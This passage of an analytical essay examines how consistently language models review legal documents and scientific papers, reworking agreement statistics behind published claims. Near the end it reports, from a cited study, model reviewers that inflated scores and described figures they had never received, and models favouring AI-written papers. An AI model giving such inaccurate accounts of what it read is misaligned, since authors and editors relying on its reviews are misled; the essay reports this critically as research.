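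That lawyer, Grossman, later judged ten of the most contested documents again without seeing the earlier decisions. Grossman confirmed only five, reversed three and changed two to "arguable". Because the documents were chosen for being contested, these results don't give a general rate of self-agreement, but they show that a senior expert's rulings can change too. e-Discovery Team's *A Modest Contribution to the Science of Search* (2013) also reports inconsistent decisions by one lawyer who reviewed 699,082 Enron documents twice, although the lawyer used a different search method each time.

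### Language models in legal review

Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026), tested Relativity's aiR for Review, a language model tool, on 1,600 documents from a real case. Measured against human reviewers' decisions, the tool had a recall of 83.9% and a precision of 84.7%. An advance version of the article's introduction gave recall as 89% and precision as 85%. The tool was less dependable at sorting documents by legal issue, where its accuracy often depended on the details of the issue.

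The researchers chose the sample with the client company and a legal review vendor. Keeling later led a comparison on about 45,000 documents at the law firm Redgrave, and Relativity published Keeling's *Results Are In* on its website as an account of an "independent study". The company that sells the tool has an interest in which results reach the public, though such ties don't make the figures wrong.

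Recall and precision don't show whether the tool would mark the same documents on a second run. None of the legal results described here measures this, although a rerun costs little compared with human review. At a recall of 83.9%, two runs could miss the same 16% of responsive documents or largely different ones. Combining the runs would find many more responsive documents only if the misses differed.

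Lawyers have disagreed for years about the value of human review when software is used to select documents. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues argued in *Humans Against the Machines* (2020) that attorney review significantly improves the set of documents a party hands over. Grossman and Cormack (2021) replied that the study contained a material error, which Keeling and colleagues deny. Grossman and Cormack also cited research in which having people check the software's selections raised precision but lowered recall, because the people removed some responsive documents.

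### When the reference standard is wrong

Almost all these studies score the model against decisions by people who make the same kinds of mistakes as the reviewers under test. In the Verizon case, for example, Oot settled the 1,487 documents on which teams A and B had disagreed, which produced a combined new review with 955 responsive documents. The original review had 488 in the same sample, and only 216 were in both. If the original review is the standard, the new one has a recall of 44% and a precision of 23%. Using the new review as the standard reverses these figures for the original, so they can't show which review was better.

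Errors in the human decisions used as the standard can make an excellent tool look mediocre. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are responsive, and human reviewers find 87 of them but also mark 18 others by mistake. Measured against those decisions, a tool that marks exactly the right 100 has a recall of 87/105, or 83%, and a precision of 87%. A tool that copied every human error would score 100% on both measures. The figures for aiR for Review are close to the perfect tool's scores, but a tool with such results might be nearly perfect or might make many mistakes of its own.

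Agreement between people gives a rough idea of the highest score to expect. Suppose there are two categories, people make independent errors at the same rate, and these errors don't change the share of documents in each category. Then

κ (perfect reviewer with a person) = √κ (person with another person)

If human reviewers agree with each other on RoB 2 at a κ of only 0.15 to 0.20, a perfect reviewer would reach a κ of only about 0.39 to 0.45 against their ratings. This range is approximate, because RoB 2 has three categories and published ratings often reflect more than one person's judgment. But the models' kappas of 0.06 to 0.13 are so far below it that unreliable human ratings probably don't explain all of the disagreement.

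Many researchers try to correct the standard by asking an expert to reread the documents on which the model and the people disagreed. In a test of aiR for Review described by Conventus Law, an expert who could see the model's reasoning reread 151 such documents and changed 10 of them to responsive. Rereading only the disagreements can uncover real mistakes, but it favors the model, because each correction turns a disagreement into an agreement and documents that both got wrong are never reread. A fairer check would include a random sample of documents on which the model and the people agreed, and would hide the model's answer from the expert.

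Researchers can also estimate how many documents everyone missed. *Identification of randomized controlled trials in systematic reviews* did this for 22,571 records, each screened by two of four people, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one screener finds n₁ relevant records, another finds n₂, and m are in both sets, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

In the example from the section on agreement coefficients, two people each included 50 abstracts and had 25 in common. If all their inclusions were correct, the estimated total of relevant abstracts is 50 × 50 / 25 = 100. Together they found 75, so about 25 are still missing. The formula assumes that the screeners miss records independently. If both tend to overlook the same ones, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. Two language models with shared errors would therefore seem to have missed fewer studies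 than they had.

A flawed standard matters less when the aim is only to rank systems. Voorhees found that search systems kept almost the same order when different people judged which documents were relevant, and *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) describes the same stability in other studies. Those rankings average over many searches, so individual disagreements tend to cancel out. That averaging doesn't help a lawyer who has to certify that one particular search was complete.

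A standard built by models also has to be checked for reliability. For *Patient-Specific Implant Design*, a medical review from October 2026, AI systems from different vendors did the screening and the appraisal. The main system's data extraction matched an AI-checked standard for 85% to 100% of records, depending on the item. The review includes a warning that these figures represent agreement between machine readings of the same text.

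## Testing the claim that AI reviewers are more consistent than people

Several research groups have reported that AI reviewers judge scientific papers more consistently than people, or agree with people as well as people agree with each other. These claims are based on measurements, but they often compare a figure for models with a human figure that measures something else. None of the studies had the same person judge a paper twice, so they can't show whether a model repeats its own judgments more consistently than a person does.

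### Five published claims

*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim, that AI evaluation "can be significantly more consistent than human peer review". It describes a system built at Meta that reviews and rewrites papers. To test the reviewing part, Zhao and colleagues had four models from OpenAI and Google accept or reject the same papers. They then compared the disagreement between models with the 23.0% and 25.9% disagreement between the NeurIPS committees.

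Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, added one model's ratings to those of each paper's human reviewers and recalculated Krippendorff's α for the enlarged panel. Adding GPT-5's ratings usually raised α slightly, which they take to mean that GPT-5 agrees with the panel better than another person would.

*Tech Overview* describes the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which gives authors feedback on their papers. On ICLR papers, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with those of one human reviewer, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers. Jiang and Ng say this suggests that the tool is approaching human-level performance.

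The other two claims are about decisions. *From Replication to Redesign* had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rank conference submissions by comparing them in pairs. The study describes the overlap between the model's choices and the conference's as "roughly on par" with that between two human committees. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested an "Automated Reviewer" they had built to judge AI-written papers. Sakana AI, where several of them work, says the reviewer "matches human performance".

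### Four kinds of agreement

Every figure for agreement among reviewers of one kind belongs in one of four cells.

| | Same reviewer twice | Two different reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| People | One person scores the same papers again | Two people score the same papers |
| Models | One model scores the same papers again | Two models score the same papers |

A fair comparison uses figures from the same column, because reviewers of any kind usually agree with themselves more than with others (see the first section).

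Zhao and colleagues report figures for both model cells and compare all of them with two human committees. The other four claims compare agreement between people with a fifth kind of agreement, between a model and a person or a human committee. That comparison can show whether a model could take a person's place on a panel, but not whether the model is consistent.

The next table fills in the cells from studies that measured models and people on the same documents with the same coefficient.

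| Study | Documents | Measure | One person twice | Two people | One model twice | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Żurawicki and colleagues | 500 ICLR papers | α | – | 0.34 | 0.76 | – |
| Żurawicki and colleagues | 500 NeurIPS papers | α | – | 0.24 | 0.47 | – |
| Baumann and colleagues | 60 ICLR papers | Correlation | – | 0.14 | – | 0.49 |
| Liu and colleagues | 160 research abstracts | ICC, single reviewer | – | 0.08 to 0.38 | – | 0.32 to 0.69 |
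| Song and colleagues | 60 exam stories | Correlation | – | 0.75 | – | 0.54 |
| Song and colleagues | 60 exam emails | Correlation | – | 0.85 | – | 0.65 |

Two models agreed with each other more than two people did on papers and abstracts, but less on exam writing. The column for one person rating the same document twice is empty. For the ICLR papers, that figure is probably between 0.34, the agreement between different people, and 1, so GPT-5's 0.76 could be above or below it.

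The 0.76 and 0.47 come from GPT-5 reviewing each paper once with a short prompt and once with a more detailed one, so an exact repeat would probably have matched better. The other four models had an α near zero or below between the same two prompts. On this measure, each agreed with itself less than two human reviewers agreed with each other about the same papers. Żurawicki and colleagues conclude that the prompt affected these models' scores more than the paper did. In some cases, α may have been low because the scores varied too little, since DeepSeek-V3, much like reviewer C, gave almost every paper the same score, an 8.

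### How APRES turns reviews into decisions

The models in the Meta study did not accept or reject papers directly. Each decision came out of a longer procedure:

1. The model reviews every paper with a rubric of about 60 criteria, each scored from 0 to 10.
2. It reads two randomly chosen papers, together with their reviews, and picks the better one. It does this 20,000 times with different pairs.
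3. Glicko-2, a rating system devised for chess players, converts the wins and losses into a rating for each paper.
4. The quarter of papers with the highest ratings count as accepted and the rest as rejected.
5. The researchers repeat the procedure with another model, or with the same one, and count the papers whose decision differs.

If two reviewers each accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of them. At the same acceptance rate, committees with the κ of the NeurIPS 2021 committees would disagree on 24.6% of papers, compared with the actual 23.0%. The disagreement percentages are therefore close enough to compare directly.

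Models from the same company, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, disagreed less than models from different companies. Many pairs from different companies still disagreed less than the human committees did, but some disagreed more than random decisions would. In those pairs, each model was less likely than average to accept a paper that the other had accepted. The test set had about 2,670 papers, so chance would typically move the disagreement between two unrelated sets of decisions by less than one percentage point. Zhao and colleagues describe agreement across companies as showing "slightly more variability", which understates this result. A conference that replaced one committee with an OpenAI model and the other with a Google model could end up with less agreement than it has now.

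The fixed quota also hides differences in severity, such as the one between Gemini and GPT-5 at Agents4Science, because accepting the top quarter of each model's list means every model accepts the same share of papers. This method suits a conference with a fixed number of places, but not a journal that accepts every paper that meets its standard.

The mix of papers may have put the models at a disadvantage. About half the papers in the full collection had been accepted, because NeurIPS publishes few of its rejected submissions. A cutoff at the top quarter therefore falls mostly among papers that people had already judged good, and the NeurIPS committees barely agreed on which of those were best.

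### More judgments per paper, and perhaps the same reviews

Each comparison involves two papers, so 20,000 comparisons give every paper about 15. A human committee at NeurIPS 2021 usually had four reviewers. Suppose one comparison by the model and one score from a person are equally reliable, at 0.3. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives a reliability of 0.87 for a rating built from 15 such judgments and 0.63 for an average of four. If the ratings follow a normal distribution and the top quarter passes, two runs of the model would disagree on about 13% of papers, and two human committees on about 22%. This is only a rough illustration, because a comparison isn't quite the same as a score, but the model's whole advantage in it comes from the number of judgments.

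Conference organizers may not care why the procedure is more stable. Models can make thousands of comparisons cheaply and people can't, so being able to average more of them is a practical advantage. But this doesn't show that a single AI review is more consistent than a single human one, which is what an author who receives one AI review would want to know.

Zhao and colleagues say they ran each model twice to get two sets of decisions, but they don't say whether the model also wrote new reviews for the second run. The reviews are part of the prompt for every comparison. If the second run reused them, any error in a review, such as a misread table, would count against the paper both times.

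This could matter a lot. Suppose 60% of the variance in ratings comes from the papers, 25% from what a particular review happened to contain, and 15% from chance in the comparisons.

| Second run | Correlation between the two sets of ratings | Papers with different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses the first reviews | 0.85 | 14% |
| Writes new reviews | 0.60 | 23% |

With these invented figures, the same model looks much more consistent than a NeurIPS committee in the first case and no better in the second. Only the second case would be comparable, because the two human committees each wrote their own reviews. This problem affects comparisons between different models less if each model wrote its own reviews.

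### What has to match

Comparing cells in the same column is necessary but not sufficient. At least five other conditions affect the figures:

- The documents should be the same, or equally varied.
- Both groups should use the same scale in a similar way. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that models used a narrower part of the rating scale than people did, which makes identical scores more likely by chance.
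- The base rates should match, or the study should correct for them.
- A single reviewer should be compared with a single reviewer, and a committee with a committee of the same size.
- Each score should rest on a similar amount of averaging. A score that combines five runs of a model is not a single reading, even though only one model produced it.

A researcher can drop the last two conditions to find out what a complete procedure delivers for its cost, but the claim should then be about the procedure.

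### Overlap with a conference's choices

*From Replication to Redesign* compares results from two conferences with different acceptance rates, which affects its claim. ICLR 2024 accepted 2,235 of 7,158 papers (31%), and the study counted the model's 2,235 highest-ranked papers as its acceptances. The conference had also accepted 918 of these, or 41%. The study compares this with a 48% overlap between the NeurIPS 2021 committees.

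But ICLR accepted 31% of papers, so a random selection of the same size would have shared about 31% of its papers with the conference. The model and ICLR disagreed on 2,634 of 7,158 papers, or 36.8%. Chance disagreement at this acceptance rate is 42.9%, so κ is 1 − 36.8 / 42.9 = 0.14. At the same rate, the κ of 0.34 between the NeurIPS 2021 committees would correspond to an overlap of about 55%. The model's agreement with ICLR therefore fell well short of the agreement between two human committees, and 41% and 48% are similar largely because the conferences differed in selectivity.

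The gap probably reflects a consistent difference between the model's choices and people's, rather than random variation. The model made 3 million comparisons for this conference at temperature 0, so an average paper took part in more than 800. A ranking based on that many comparisons per paper should barely change on a rerun.

In the study's more conventional setup, the model wrote three reviews of each paper and combined them into one rating. Most ratings were a 6 or a 7. Selecting papers by these ratings was only slightly better than random selection at finding those that later attracted many citations, so similar ratings were not a sign of good judgment here.

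### The Automated Reviewer and its F1 score

Lu and colleagues had a model write five reviews of each ICLR paper and then, acting as area chair, make a decision based on all five. They compared its agreement with ICLR's decisions to the agreement between the two NeurIPS 2021 committees. Balanced accuracy averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. F1 combines the first of these shares with the share of the reviewer's acceptances that are right.

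| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR papers 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR papers 2025 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 52% | 17% |

The last two columns show shares of the papers that the conference, or the first committee, had rejected and accepted, respectively. The 2025 papers appeared after the model's training data ended, so it can't have seen the decisions on them in training.

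Sakana AI correctly points out that the AI reviewer's F1 score exceeds agreement between people, but this means little because F1 rises with the share of accepted papers, and that share was higher in the ICLR samples than at NeurIPS. A rule that accepts every paper would score 0.52 on the older ICLR papers and 0.61 on those from 2025, both higher than the human committee's 0.49 at NeurIPS.

Balanced accuracy is a better basis for the claim, since a reviewer that accepts every paper scores only 0.50 at any base rate. The κ values calculated from the error rates in the table lead to a similar conclusion. They are about 0.33 for the older papers and 0.29 for the newer ones, compared with 0.34 for the human committees. The Automated Reviewer therefore agreed with ICLR's decisions about as well as one NeurIPS committee agreed with the other, though on different papers.

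It was also far more lenient than either, accepting about 58% of the older papers and 66% of the newer ones, including roughly half of those the conference had rejected. An editor who wants to avoid losing good papers might accept this leniency, but a conference with limited space would have to rank papers by its scores instead of following its decisions. Lu and colleagues average five reviews for replicability, but they compare it with people on agreement with decisions, not on agreement with a second run.

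### Adding GPT-5 to a human panel

Żurawicki and colleagues avoided several of these problems. They used the same papers and the same coefficient for models and people, and each model gave one rating per prompt, as each person did. They sampled 100 papers from each conference and year. The table shows α for the human reviewers alone and after adding GPT-5.

| Year | ICLR, people | ICLR, with GPT-5 | NeurIPS, people | NeurIPS, with GPT-5 |
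|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.367 | 0.390 | 0.261 | 0.297 |
| 2022 | 0.359 | 0.376 | 0.176 | 0.253 |
| 2023 | 0.333 | 0.360 | 0.257 | 0.256 |
| 2024 | 0.345 | 0.354 | 0.241 | 0.240 |
| 2025 | 0.320 | 0.324 | 0.257 | 0.262 |

These changes look small partly because most of the enlarged panel is still human. A paper with four human reviewers has six pairs of people, and adding GPT-5 creates four more pairs. The new α is therefore roughly a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on agreement between people and 40% on agreement between GPT-5 and people. For ICLR, α rose on average from 0.345 to 0.361, which implies that agreement between GPT-5 and a person is about 0.38. For NeurIPS, the same calculation gives about 0.30, compared with 0.24 between people.

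GPT-5 did not get this result by giving average scores. In a typical ICLR panel, a reviewer who gave every paper the average human score would lower α from about 0.34 to 0.26. Such a reviewer's scores are often close to each person's, but they also reduce the overall variation in scores, which α uses to estimate how much disagreement to expect by chance. DeepSeek's constant 8s lowered the average ICLR figure further, to 0.14, because an 8 is also well above what people usually give. Gemma and Qwen also reduced agreement in every year. OpenReviewer, a model trained specifically on conference reviews, reduced it in seven of the ten samples, but usually by much less.

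The advantage over people is less certain for recent papers. GPT-5 raised α most for papers from 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS and from 2021 to 2023 at ICLR. For 2024 and 2025, α changed by at most 0.009. Reviews of the older papers had been public for years and could have been in GPT-5's training data, so it may have memorized how people judged them. The pattern could also be due to chance, because each sample had only 100 papers. Human reviewers' growing use of language models is an unlikely explanation, because it should have raised agreement with GPT-5 in the later years.

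For the newest papers, GPT-5 agrees with a human panel about as well as another person would. Its agreement with itself under two prompts is a separate result, and there is no human figure to compare it with.

### The highest correlation a reviewer can reach

Jiang and Ng report a correlation of 0.42 between an AI reviewer's scores and a human reviewer's. Whether that is low depends on how high the correlation could be. Suppose each person's score combines a view that all reviewers share with a personal part, which includes both lasting opinions and chance, and that different people's personal parts are unrelated. Two people's scores then correlate only through the shared view, so their correlation of 0.41 is the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from that view.

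As with κ in the previous section, even a perfect measure of the shared view would correlate with one person's score at only the square root of this figure, √0.41, or 0.64. For any model,

correlation (model, person) = correlation (model, shared view) × √correlation (person, person)

The AI reviewer's correlation of 0.42 should be judged against a ceiling of 0.64 rather than 1. Dividing 0.42 by 0.64 gives a correlation of 0.66 between the AI's score and the reviewers' shared view. A single human reviewer's correlation with that shared view is 0.64, so by this measure the AI is about as good a guide to what reviewers have in common as one reviewer picked at random.

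Jiang and Ng tested the score on only 147 papers, so the 95% confidence interval for the 0.42 correlation runs from about 0.28 to 0.54. Their system rates each paper on seven qualities, such as originality and soundness, and they weighted these ratings to fit human scores on another 150 ICLR papers. A model's overall rating without this fitting might agree less closely with human reviewers.

Jiang and Ng report no reruns, so the reliability of the AI's score is unknown. If it were 0.95, which is plausible for a steady model, the variance in scores would divide as follows:

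| Source of variance | One person | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The view that people share | 41% | 43% |
| Stable judgments outside that view | Unknown | 52% |
| Chance variation between runs or occasions | Unknown | 5% |

Over half of the variance in the AI's scores would then come from judgments that it repeats every time but that people do not share. A model with a reliability of only 0.43 could have the same correlation of 0.42 with people, but its stable judgments would match the shared human view perfectly and the rest of the variance would be noise. A researcher could tell the two models apart by running each one a second time, but not from their correlation with people.

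The distinction determines whether averaging helps. The personal parts of people's scores tend to cancel out, so the average of four people would correlate at 0.86 with the shared view. Averaging four runs of the model with a reliability of 0.95 would raise its correlation only from 0.66 to 0.67. One AI review may therefore be about as informative as one human review, but four from the same model are far less informative than four human reviews. For the less reliable model, averaging runs would work almost as well as adding human reviewers.

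These calculations assume that reviewers' personal views are independent. If reviewers fall into schools of thought, part of the apparent consensus may be only the larger school's view, and a model could depart from it by agreeing with the smaller school.

### Is the shared human view the right standard?

A defender of AI review can reply that a model that consistently disagrees with human reviewers isn't necessarily wrong. Hatzel and colleagues treat human reviews as the gold standard for judging AI reviewers, but human reviewers can share a preference for fashionable topics or familiar methods. A model without that preference would agree with them less but be more accurate.

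Some evidence supports this reply. Kim and colleagues asked scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews, rather than judging the reviews by how much reviewers agreed. On a combined measure of whether the criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. The comparison favors the models because people also listed minor points, which lowered their scores. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human did.

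The pairwise ranking in *From Replication to Redesign* shows even more clearly that a different choice can be defensible. Despite the κ of only 0.14, the papers it selected later averaged 20.0 citations, compared with 19.4 for the papers people had accepted and 8.6 for a random selection. The conference's choices had an advantage, because acceptance brings a paper attention. When the researchers made the model accept the same mix of research areas as the conference, the average was still 19.0, so a preference for popular areas doesn't explain much of the result.

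However, a reviewer that favors conventional papers from well-known laboratories may do well on citation counts for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. The model favored papers that resembled others at the same conference, and ten institutions produced 37.2% of its top selections, compared with 26.7% of the conference's own. It also accepted 12% of papers on learning theory, while people had accepted 50%.

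Zhao and colleagues also use citations as evidence, but their result only weakly supports the claim that the models recognize important work better than people do. Predictions of the number of influential citations were off by an average of just under 2 when based on their best rubrics, and by about 5 when based on human review scores. However, the papers in their collection averaged only 2.07 such citations. If the test papers were typical, predicting zero for every paper would be off by an average of about 2.07, which is nearly as accurate as the best rubrics.

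Other departures from human opinion are harder to defend. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), models from several families gave higher scores to papers written by a language model than to papers written by people. When human annotators compared 15 pairs with especially large score gaps, they preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3%. The sample is tiny and deliberately extreme, but the models' shared preference looks more like a bias toward familiar prose than an insight that people lack. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), model reviewers made judgments that are wrong by any standard, because they missed verified errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had never received.

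Repeatability also has value apart from accuracy. If two papers are equally good and luck decides which one is accepted, the rejected author has a fair complaint. A stable bias is also easier to correct than noise, because an editor can measure it on a set of test papers and adjust for it. Noise harms authors too. Jiang and Ng began their project after talking to a student whose paper had been rejected six times in three years, with about six months between rounds of feedback.

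But inconsistency among human reviewers also gives authors a second chance. A learning theorist whose paper one committee undervalues can submit it elsewhere and may find reviewers who understand it. If every conference used the same highly repeatable model, and that model scored learning theory papers too low, every conference would reject the paper.
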